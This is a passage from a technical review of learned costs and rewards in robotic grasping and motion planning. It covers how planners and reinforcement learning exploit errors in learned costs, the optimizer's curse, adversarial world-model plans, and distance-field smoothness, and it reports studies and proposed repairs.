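Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap, because the novel objects could be harder to grasp. *Skeleton-Guided Geometry-Aware Auto-Labeling for Robotic Grasping* (2026) reports results for a geometric method that has no learned scoring network and did not learn from the training objects' grasps. Its score also fell, from 38.2 on seen objects to 18.3 on novel ones.

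If difficulty reduces every method's score by the same proportion, MMGNet should score about 37 on the novel objects, and unfamiliarity would account for only about 4 points of its 45-point gap. If difficulty instead lowers every score by the same 20 points, unfamiliarity would account for about 25. Neither assumption is safe for methods that differ so much in quality, so the benchmark leaves the size of unfamiliarity's effect uncertain.

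Some of the lost points come from errors in ranking grasps, which is what a learned cost is used for. Wang and colleagues show one GraspNet-1Billion scene in which the baseline network scored a failed grasp high and a successful one low. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GraRe*, found the same problem across the benchmark with five detectors. In most camera views, the detector had proposed a workable grasp, but it often ranked worse ones higher.

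Yuan and colleagues trained a second network to re-rank the same candidates. With the RealSense camera, re-ranking raised the weakest detector's average score from 35.9 to 49.4 and the strongest detector's from 58.1 to 60.0. On novel objects, the strongest detector's score rose only from 32.0 to 32.6. Better ranking therefore corrected many of the weakest detector's errors but did little for the strongest detector on unfamiliar objects.

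### Errors in the object's pose and hidden side

Even an accurate cost function gives misleading results if the robot's estimate of the object's position is wrong. Suppose the vision software places a mug 2 cm too far to the left. The cost function may correctly rate a handle grasp as best for a mug in that position, but the fingers will miss the handle.

Burde, Burget and Sattler (2026), in *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping*, measured how errors in an object's estimated pose affect grasping. They simulated about 18.9 million grasps with 21 household objects and nine grippers, using only grasps that succeed when the robot knows the exact pose. 89.9% of those grasps still succeeded when the program FoundationPose estimated the pose, compared with 59.4% when another program, MegaPose, did. Errors in position predicted failure much better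 than errors in rotation, and success dropped sharply once the error passed a certain size.

The same study tested 3D models reconstructed from photographs. Most yielded fewer usable grasps than the exact models, and with the poorer reconstructions this was mainly because the gripper collided with the real object. But if enough usable grasps remained and the pose was accurate, the success rate hardly changed. The simulated objects floated in empty space, so on a crowded shelf the same pose errors could also drive the gripper into neighbouring dishes.

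Noise in the depth measurements has a similar effect. Cao and colleagues paired real colour images with computer-generated depth points, then added strong random errors to the points without retraining MMGNet. Its average score fell from 67 to 39, while a version without colour images fell from 64 to 16. The colour images helped because they contained information that the noisy depth points had lost.

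Better pose estimators have already removed many failures, and more training data would improve guesses about an object's hidden side. But the robot still needs a second view when it can't infer the hidden side from the visible front, as with the hidden handle.

### Demonstrations that fit several costs

Another weakness of costs learned from people is that many different costs fit the same demonstrations. Finn and colleagues note that most practical methods limited the choice with hand-designed features. Even sensible features can leave the intended cost undetermined.

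Suppose a person guides the arm as it carries a mug of hot coffee across a table one metre wide. In every demonstration, someone sits at the right-hand edge with a laptop in front of them, and the mug passes on the left. The intended rule is to keep hot coffee away from the person. For simplicity, only the mug's sideways position x matters, measured in metres from the left edge. Nearness to an object is 1 minus the sideways distance to it, and the cost is

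c = w_L n_L + w_P n_P

where n_L is nearness to the laptop, n_P is nearness to the person, and the two weights are learned.

When the laptop and the person are both at the right-hand edge, each nearness equals x, so the cost is (w_L + w_P)x. The demonstrations can therefore determine the sum of the weights but not the individual weights. The table compares a path at x = 0.2 with one at x = 0.8 when the laptop moves to the left-hand edge and the person stays on the right.

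| Weights learned | Training scenes: left path, right path | Laptop moved: left path, right path | Choice after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, laptop 0 (intended) | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | Left, away from the person |
| Person 0, laptop 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 | Right, close to the person |
| Person 0.5, laptop 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | No preference |

All three costs are equal for every path in the training scenes. A few demonstrations with the laptop and the person apart could distinguish them, but more demonstrations with the laptop in front of the person would not, and neither would a test on held-out scenes of that kind.

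Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated tasks with a known true reward. They used the true reward to label which of two motions was better, and trained a network to learn a reward from 52,326 such comparisons. They then used reinforcement learning to train one robot to maximise the learned reward and, for comparison, trained another on the true reward.

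| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test comparisons | Task success, learned reward | Task success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. The learned reward used the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The two agree in front of the mouth. Behind the head, the distance grows again but the signed difference keeps falling below zero, so the learned reward rated a spoon behind the head above one at the mouth. High accuracy on the test comparisons did not reveal the error because they came from separate motions generated in the same way as the training motions.

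A count of 52,326 comparisons may also overstate the variety in the data. It is exactly the number of pairs that 324 motions can form, and comparing the same motions in more combinations adds no new situations.

The scratching task is the clearest evidence that more data of the same kind may not be enough. Tien and colleagues enlarged the dataset and the network, removed irrelevant inputs, and used error-free comparisons, but the robot still failed. Performance rose sharply when they added an input indicating whether the robot had completed a scratch. In a separate feeding test, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network could observe all the relevant information and 4.0% of the time when information about the food was missing. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food.

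Two newer methods collect more informative data from people. In *Masked IRL* (2025), Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues had a Franka arm carry a coffee mug past a laptop and a person. The demonstrator also gave an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marked which of the 19 numbers describing the scene mattered for that instruction, and training penalised the reward network if its output changed when the other numbers did. In the table example, the intended instruction would be to stay away from the person, so the laptop's position would be irrelevant.

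In simulation, an earlier method that used language only as an extra input needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the new method. On the real arm, the new method's motions fell short of the best available ones by 44.8% less than the earlier method's. With perfectly accurate markings, the reduction was 59.4%, so the language model's mistakes still made the chosen motions worse.

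*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, infers that the person has not specified them, and asks for demonstrations that specify them. These requests worked better than random ones or passive data collection. But in the coffee example, nearness to the laptop would vary as little as nearness to the person, so this test alone might not detect the confusion between the two.

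### How far scale and simulation have narrowed the gap

Real progress supports the case for more data. On a real arm, MMGNet succeeded in 84.1% of attempts on seen and similar household objects and 81.4% on novel ones, a much smaller difference than in the benchmark. A robot needs only one workable grasp, whereas the benchmark evaluates 50. With about 140 attempts per group, the true difference could be around 10 points, or there could be none.

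*GraspBench* (Basit, Poudel and Shafique, 2026) tested six grasp generators in simulation on four arms, with 540 combinations of arm, object and placement for each generator. GraspGen, which learned from simulated grasps, had the highest success rate, 73.1%. The next best reached 63.5%, and the other four ranged from 33.0% to 48.0%. Success varied considerably with the arm and the object's shape, even though each scene held a single object and the depth images had no added noise. Not every failure was an error in the grasp score, because the arm also had to reach the object and lift it.

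*MoMa-NMP* (2026) describes a neural planner for whole-body motion of a mobile robot with an arm. The planner succeeded 87.0% of the time in simulation and 77.5% in unfamiliar real scenes, where it did substantially better than classical planners. It often hit chairs, which the pillars and tables in its training scenes did not represent well, and small nearby obstacles that were completely hidden from its sensors. Training on chairs would probably reduce collisions with them. Training might also make the robot more careful around blind spots, but the robot would still be unable to detect what is in them.

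An experiment could separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. Researchers would divide a large collection of objects into two halves, train one model on each half, and test both models on every object with a real arm. Each object would be in only one model's training set, so differences in difficulty would cancel out. They would then repeat the experiment with ten and a hundred times as many training objects. If the models' advantage on the objects they were trained on shrank towards zero, that would be strong evidence that more training data can remove this source of error. If the advantage levelled off well above zero, engineers would need better inputs, a different model or protection outside the cost function.

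For costs learned from people, the corresponding experiment would compare a cost learned from thousands of ordinary demonstrations with one learned from a few dozen chosen to separate features that usually occur together. Both would need to be tested in scenes where those features occur separately, such as a table with the laptop on one side and the person on the other.

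## How optimisation finds the errors in a learned cost

A learned cost can be accurate on average and still produce bad plans, because the planner chooses the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. A grasp can have a low predicted cost because it is good or because the network underestimates its cost. The more grasps the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one whose cost the network badly underestimates.

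### The selection effect

Suppose a planner compares several equally good grasps of the mug, and the network's errors in predicting their costs are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The prediction for any single grasp is right on average, but the planner picks the grasp with the lowest predicted cost, which the network has usually underestimated. With 10 candidates, the average underestimate is about 1.5 standard deviations of the error. It rises to about 2.5 with 100 candidates and 3.2 with 1,000.

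Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In a 2007 correction to that paper, they calculated the size of the effect for a choice among three options. When the three are equally good, the chosen option falls short of its estimated value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, and at three standard deviations it is 0.07, because the best option is then nearly always chosen.

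The effect is harmless if all the grasps are equally good, since any of them would pick up the mug. It becomes dangerous when the network makes larger errors on some kinds of grasp than on others. Suppose familiar grasps have a true cost of 0.30 and unfamiliar grasps have a true cost of 0.60. The network's errors average zero on both kinds, but their standard deviation is 0.05 on familiar grasps and 0.20 on unfamiliar ones.

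| Candidates of each kind | Lowest prediction, familiar grasps | Lowest prediction, unfamiliar grasps | Planner's usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.29 | Familiar |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.10 | Unfamiliar |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | −0.05 | Unfamiliar |

The planner usually picks a good grasp when it has 10 candidates of each kind. When it has 100 or more of each, it usually picks one with twice the cost, even though the network is the same.

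Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that moves each estimate towards what past experience would suggest, and moves it further the less reliable it is. If past grasps had costs averaging 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the estimated cost of the best familiar grasp among 100 rises from 0.17 to 0.20 and that of the best unfamiliar one from 0.10 to 0.32, so the familiar grasp again has the lower estimate. Like the cautious costs described earlier, this works only if engineers know how large the errors are for each kind of grasp.

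*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the extra true cost caused by errors that average zero, do not depend on the true costs and have a spread of at most σ. When the planner chooses among N candidates, the true cost of its choice exceeds that of the best candidate by at most 2σ√(2 ln N) on average, which is about 7.4σ for 1,000 candidates. An error that all the candidates share does not affect the choice.

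The proof also assumes that the list of candidates is fixed in advance. The cross-entropy method (CEM) violates that assumption because it draws each new batch around the best-scoring candidates from the last one. If those candidates are overrated, the next batch contains more like them. Similarly, a planner that uses a learned collision distance to find the shortest path with positive predicted clearance tends to keep paths whose clearance the network overestimates.

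### Why low training error is not enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how much worse the robot's behaviour is than the best available behaviour, judged by the true reward. If the training data cover every situation, a small enough average error does guarantee low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a learned reward to achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour does not remove the problem in general.

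Suppose costs run from 0 to 1, and one in every thousand grasps in the training data is of an unusual kind that always drops the mug, so its true cost is 1. The network predicts a cost of 0.1 for that kind and the correct cost for every other grasp. Its average error is 0.0009, which looks excellent. But if the best grasp has a true cost of 0.2, the planner picks the unusual one, and the regret is 0.8.

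Ruling this out requires the average error to be small compared with the rarest kind of grasp's share of the data. If every kind of grasp makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is ε, the error on any one kind is at most ε/p, and the regret is at most 2ε/p. If p is one in a thousand, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005. For a seven-joint arm, the earlier grid of five values per joint has 78,125 cells. Even if the data cover them equally, the same guarantee requires an average error below about 0.0000006.

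The theorem shows that such failures can occur, but finding out how common they are requires experiments. The learned feeding reward that favoured a spoon behind the head is one example. Jia and colleagues found another in Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Their planner used CEM with a world model called DINO-WM. The cost was the usual one for such models, the distance in latent space between the predicted and goal images.

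They measured how well the cost separated successes from failures with the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random success ahead of a random failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cost scored 0.94 on the images that the simulator reached, but only 0.54 on the world model's predictions of those images. The lowest-cost candidate failed in 68 of 112 tasks, and in all 68 the true outcome was further from the goal than the model had predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3. The demonstrated solution had a true cost of zero, but its predicted cost was typically 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the plans that CEM preferred.

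Testing this cost only on real images would not have revealed the problem. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar problem with a learned cost trained on real images. Its error was 74% higher on states generated by a released world model than on real ones. After training on both kinds of state, the difference was 11%. On the world model used to develop the method, the difference was only 3%, so the problem became visible only with a second model.

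### When a longer search makes the plan worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, directly tested the effect of search length. They took released world models, ran CEM for 30 iterations with 300 candidates each, and executed the current plan in a simulator after every iteration. If the plan succeeds at an early iteration but fails at a later one, the additional search has made it worse.

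On Wall, a navigation task where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 0.56 after 11 optimisation iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, while the true cost rose after iteration 11. Success also fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a simulated robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

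Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a classifier confidently mislabel them. Their adversarial rate is the share of problems on which the final plan fails, among those that the plan from at least one iteration solves. They measured it for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control), a sampling planner that averages its candidates, weighting low-cost ones much more heavily.

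| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved at some iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
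| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| PushT (T-shaped block) | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven combinations lost at least 14% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. This rate makes the damage look larger than the fall in success does, because it counts every problem that any of the 30 plans solved. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of 148 problems at some point, but only about 83 in its best iteration and 58 in its last. Some of the losses may therefore be borderline plans that succeeded once by luck. However, in every case where Tian and colleagues could compare the successful plan with the failing one (61 on Wall and 21 on Cube),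 the model gave the failing plan the lower cost.

The worst results, those on Wall, also have an unusual cause, which is a labelling error in the training data. The same action moves the agent twice as far in the images as in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. It underestimated by half how far an action moves the position, and the adversarial plans used oversized actions that exploited this error. After training on corrected positions, the adversarial rate of CEM fell from 52% to 5%, and success rose from 0.39 to 0.82. The steep decline on Wall therefore mainly shows what a hidden labelling error can do. Cube and Reacher are better evidence that the problem can arise without one, although the net fall on Cube was only four points.

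Tian and colleagues then tried to detect the failing plans. On problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration, they tested whether any score could separate later plans that still worked from those that no longer did. The predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better than guessing, because the planner had selected plans whose predicted final states looked like real, successful ones. The best score had an AUROC of 0.63.

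Limiting each action to the range in the training data raised the success rate on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.61 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.70 on TwoRoom. Without the limit, only 3% of the actions on Cube were outside the range. The adversarial plans on Cube combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted badly.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

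The repair that Tian and colleagues propose, the round-trip check, compares the planned actions with the motion that the world model predicts for them. These models predict one state for every block of five actions. A small extra network, trained on the world model's own data, takes two consecutive states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. For a plan a with H blocks, the mismatch is

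r(a) = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s(a_t)‖²

where ẑ_t and ẑ_{t+1} are consecutive predicted states, g is the small network's estimate and s(a_t) is the actual sum of the planned actions in block t. The planner then minimises

ĉ(a) + β(σ_c/σ_r) r(a)

where ĉ is the original predicted cost, σ_c and σ_r are the spreads of the cost and the mismatch among the current candidates, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

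The network estimates the sum because two states do not determine the individual actions. Five moves of 1 unit can end in the same place as moves of 2, 0, 2, 0 and 1 units. On TwoRoom, the network predicted the sums almost perfectly, while a version that predicted each action did no better than guessing the average.

With the check, CEM's success rate after all 30 iterations rose from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall, from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.81 on TwoRoom. The adversarial rate on Wall fell from 52% to 10%. The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 0.56 to 0.94. The smallest gains were about four points, including one on Reacher, where the joint torques do not simply add up. Planning took 0.2% longer on Wall and 3.1% longer on Cube. An ensemble of five world models with a penalty on their disagreement reached a success rate of 0.61 on Wall.

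The check improved all seven planners with high adversarial rates, and the improvement was statistically significant for five of them. Of the six with low rates, five did slightly or considerably worse with it, and one fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Engineers should therefore measure the adversarial rate first, which requires about 50 test problems and a simulator.

The check can detect only errors that make the predicted motion disagree with the commands. Suppose a world model correctly predicts the gripper's path but wrongly predicts that a slippery mug will stay between the fingers. The predicted arm motion agrees with the commands, so the mismatch may be small even though the robot will drop the mug.

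### When the optimiser trains a policy

A planner searches again for each new task, whereas reinforcement learning uses the learned reward thousands of times to change the robot's policy. Any error in the reward that the policy exploits during training therefore becomes part of the robot's learned behaviour. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CRITICHACK* using Robometer, a reward model that estimates from eight frames of a robot's attempt the probability that it followed the instruction.

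Luo and colleagues instructed a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and did not complete the task. The policy initially succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. They trained it five times with Robometer's score as the reward and five times with the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

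| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that training with Robometer was working. The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm, where Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials of the starting policy and 120 after each type of training. Training with Robometer raised success from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong-object failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Training with the simulator's measure raised success to 20.0% and wrong-object failures to 10.0%. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a clear direction but an uncertain size, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points.

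Robometer's overall accuracy was also misleading. On the starting policy's attempts, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that accomplished little, and those were easy to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.914. For the 72 wrong-object failures it was 0.539, close to guessing. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

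(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Robometer's scores reflected whether a drawer was opening but not whether it was the right one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the top drawer" and rescored the same recordings, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle drawer.

### Predicting exploitation before training

The explanation for the drawer results also gives a test that engineers can run before training. Reinforcement learning often maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The best policy under that objective is

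new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the attempt's reward. When β is large, so that training changes the policy only a little, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts.

On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt had its group's average score and β were 1, successes would rise from 17% to 23% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 18%, while the remaining failures would fall from 69% to 58%. Successes and wrong-object failures would both become more common because they score much higher than the remaining failures, so wrong-object failures can increase without outscoring successes.

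The test has four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on a set of test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

Choosing the right group for the last step requires some understanding of the policy. On a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a similar cube. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube usually replaced stacking the right one. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the scores of those two outcomes. They tested three arrangements and predicted trouble in one. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% there and eliminated the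 error in the other two.

The prediction was right in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made it before training in seven of them. The test takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its main limitation is that it can only reveal kinds of failure that someone has already thought to look for and label.

Luo and colleagues use the simulator to repair the reward. After each attempt, they return every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, render the images again and score them with Robometer, so an attempt that opened only the upper drawer appears to have accomplished nothing. The average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, and training no longer made these failures more common. On the real arm, the policies trained this way succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened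 the wrong drawer in 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong-object stacks.

Withholding the reward whenever another object moved did not work on the drawer task, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. But re-rendering creates a safety problem. If the arm knocks over a dish while reaching for the mug, the simulator puts the dish back before the reward model receives the images, so the reward cannot discourage the damage and a separate penalty or constraint would be needed.

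### Stopping early, limiting the search and staying near the data

Stopping early helps when the search finds good plans first and then replaces them with overrated ones. Tian and colleagues chose a stopping point on separate problems and raised success from 0.39 to 0.56 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.68 on Cube, but saw no gain on TwoRoom. The round-trip check did better on all three without stopping early. In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) varied one planning decision on a block-pushing task and found 9 successes in 16 cases after 4 updates, 8 after 8 updates and 7 after 12. All the changes came from a single scene, so this is weak evidence of a general decline.

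When the optimiser trains a policy, stopping early may reduce the benefit as well as the harm. In a second drawer study by Luo and colleagues, success had risen by 3.1 points and wrong-object failures by 2.0 points halfway through training. By the end, the increases were 8.4 and 3.8 points. Gentler training slowed the exploitation but did not prevent it.

A planner can fail because its learned cost is wrong or because its search missed a good plan. Jia and colleagues distinguish the two cases by using the planner's cost to score a solution known to work. If that solution has a lower cost than every plan the planner tried, the search is at fault. If the planner's failed plan has the lower cost, the cost is at fault. With DINO-WM, the search was at fault in 17 of 20 failures on a block-pushing task, and the cost was at fault in all 67 failures on Metaworld. Searching four times as many candidates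 raised success from 62 to 70 of 96 tasks on a standard set of block-pushing problems. On Metaworld, success went from 45 to 43 of 112 tasks, although the predicted cost fell in 108 of the 112.

*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie et al., 2026) found that many failures blamed on world models disappear with a better search. The models read actions in blocks of five, and in the block-pushing data the actions within a block are usually similar. The standard CEM chooses all five independently, so most of its variation is jitter that the training data rarely contain. When CEM instead chose one action per block and repeated it five times, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, with the same models, costs and number of candidates. At least 55% of the original failures were avoidable without changing the cost (38% at the lower end of the 95% confidence range).

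The new search explores useful movements more widely but also excludes many plans unlike the training data, so the result does not show that more searching is always safe. Repeating actions lowered success on the block-pushing task with another planner, which executes a single sampled plan. Under that planner, 35.4% of the five-step movements in this task left the training range, compared with 0.7% under CEM.

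The search method also matters. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* compares the model's predicted distance to the goal with the true distance in a simulated maze. The gap grew as a gradient planner ran, but there was almost no gap with CEM. Tian and colleagues also found no adversarial plans for CEM with DINO-WM in the maze, but their results on Wall show that CEM is not always so robust.

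A planner that stays near demonstrated motions avoids regions where the learned cost is least reliable. Jia and colleagues retrieved recorded motions whose start and end matched the robot's current and desired positions. They either started CEM from these motions or executed the average of the 30 nearest without using the world model. Executing the average succeeded on 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks. Using the world model to choose among the same 30 motions succeeded on 84 or 87, depending on the model.

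Averaging worked much less well when the path had to be precise. On Wall, it solved 3 of 64 tasks because the recorded motions passed through the door at different times. Starting CEM from those motions solved 59. Averaging a handle grasp and a rim grasp could similarly put the fingers where there is nothing to hold. The method also needs many demonstrations and the robot's final position. Without that position, it solved only 13 of the 168 Metaworld tasks.

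Whether CEM or averaging works better depends on how accurate the world model is. In one test on the block-pushing task, CEM started from recorded motions and solved 86 of 96 problems with DINO-WM at full numerical precision, while averaging solved 53. When Jia and colleagues stored the model's predictor with only 4 bits per number, CEM solved 6. Averaging still solved 53 because it does not use the model.

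Replanning limits how long the robot follows a bad plan. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports that observing the real outcome and replanning after every step raised success from 36% to 52% when the planner looked 30 steps ahead. Tian and colleagues found that a second plan brought ordinary CEM to 0.88 on Wall, almost level with the 0.89 it reached with the round-trip check. An arm can recover by replanning if its gripper has stopped short of the mug, but not if the first plan has already knocked the mug off the shelf.

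## Whether smoothness makes motion safer

Adversarial training gave world-model costs a broader valley with fewer local minima, and gradient planners then completed more simulated tasks. Some researchers also recommend smooth functions for safety, but "smooth" can refer to several properties that don't always occur together.

### Four meanings of smoothness

A cost has useful gradients if, from most starting points, its slope leads the planner towards better motions. A grasp classifier with plateaus lacks this property. A cost has a small Lipschitz constant if its value never changes quickly. The constant, L, is the smallest number for which

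|c(q) − c(q′)| ≤ L‖q − q′‖

holds for every pair of configurations. A trajectory is smooth if the joints speed up and slow down gradually. And a cost is correct if its numbers match what really happens, for example if a predicted clearance of 3 cm means that the arm is 3 cm from the shelf.

A cost that equals zero everywhere has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant but gives the planner no direction. A function that adds 5 cm to every true distance has the right slopes, but it lets the arm overlap the shelf by almost 5 cm. A trajectory in which every joint turns at a constant speed is very smooth but may still pass through a board.

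### How smoothing can hide a shelf board

Suppose a gripper, treated as a single point, moves up and down past a board 2 cm thick. If x is its height in centimetres from the board's centre, its true signed distance to the board is |x| − 1. Averaging this distance over the 5 cm on either side of each point gives x²/10 + 1.5 within 5 cm of the centre and leaves the distance unchanged further away.

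| Height from the board's centre (cm) | True distance (cm) | Smoothed distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 1 (the board's surface) | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0 | −1 | 1.5 |

The smoothed function has no kink, its slope never exceeds 1, and its average error over a metre of travel is less than 1 mm. But it is positive everywhere, so a planner that requires a positive distance would send the gripper through the board. Requiring more than 1.6 cm of clearance would prevent this, but an engineer would have to know the size of the error to choose that figure.

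Limiting the slope during training can make a thin obstacle easier to miss. If a function is zero at both surfaces of the board and its slope is at most L, its value at the centre can be no lower than −L. An error has to exceed 1 to hide the board's centre when the slope is 1, but only 0.1 when the slope is 0.1. The network's errors would therefore have to shrink along with the slope.

Smoothing can also make a planner too cautious. Halfway between two solid blocks 4 cm apart, the true distance to the nearest block is 2 cm, but the same averaging gives −0.5 cm. The planner would treat the gap as closed and might never reach a mug behind it.

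### Distances in the room and in joint angles

A workspace distance is the number of centimetres between the arm and an obstacle. A configuration-space distance is the smallest joint movement that would bring them into contact:

d(q) = min ‖q − q′‖, over all configurations q′ in which the arm touches an obstacle

Configuration space distance is measured in radians. Li, Chi and colleagues (2024) introduced it for robot arms in *Configuration Space Distance Fields for Manipulation Planning* because workspace distance changes unevenly as the joints turn. The same turn may move the fingertips 8 mm if made at the shoulder but only 1 mm if made at the wrist. If the arm is stretched out straight towards a board, a small joint turn may move the fingertips sideways and hardly any closer to the board, so the workspace distance has almost no slope for the planner to follow.

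*Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space* (Cui, Pu and colleagues, 2026) measured how unevenly a simulated six-joint arm turns joint motion into tool motion. For the same amount of joint motion, the tool typically moved about 18 times as far in its easiest direction as in its hardest, and at most 50,000 times as far.

The steepest slope of a true configuration-space distance is one almost everywhere. If the joints move by 0.1 radians, the distance to the nearest contact cannot change by more than 0.1, because the arm could undo the movement and then continue to the old contact. If the joints move directly towards the nearest contact, the distance falls by exactly 0.1.

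The exceptions are configurations with two equally near contacts. Suppose one joint swings the forearm between two boards, touching the lower one at 0 radians and the upper one at 0.4. At joint angle q, the distance is the smaller of q and 0.4 − q, so its slope jumps from +1 to −1 at 0.2 radians. Cui and colleagues prove that, outside the collision region, the distance has a gradient exactly where the nearest contact is unique. A correct distance therefore has kinks, and a network that rounds them off becomes less accurate.

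These kinks can help a planner. The method in *Funnel planning and control for manipulators using neural Signed Configuration Distance Functions* moves each point of a path away from its nearest obstacle until a different obstacle becomes the nearest. It then narrows down where the switch happens and puts the point there, because clearance is greatest at the switch. Smoothing away the kinks would remove the signal used to find the switch.

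Giving the distance a sign also helps a planner move a robot out of collision. In *Fast and Safe Trajectory Optimization for Mobile Manipulators With Neural Configuration Space*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) give the example of a one-joint arm overlapping an obstacle. Without a sign, the distance to the edge of the collision region is largest where the overlap is deepest, so a planner that tries to increase the distance keeps the arm there. If distances inside that region count as negative, increasing the distance moves the arm toward the edge.

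### Accurate slopes with inaccurate distances

Engineers often add a penalty during training that pushes the network's slope towards one. Cui and colleagues trained several networks this way. Outside the collision region, the networks' slopes averaged between 0.994 and 0.998, and none of the networks exceeded the Lipschitz limit of 1 on any tested pair of configurations. Yet the self-collision network's errors averaged 0.043 radians, and 5% exceeded 0.14 radians, or about 8 degrees.

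Some of the error comes from the training labels. Engineers usually compute a label by searching a stored list of contact configurations for the nearest one. If the true nearest contact is missing from the list, the label is too large. Cui and colleagues note that such labels are never smaller than the exact distance, so this error always makes the arm look safer than it is. Li, Chi and colleagues warn that a sparse list gives an "overly smooth" distance. They reduce the problem by comparing only the joints that come before the link in contact, since later joints cannot affect that contact.

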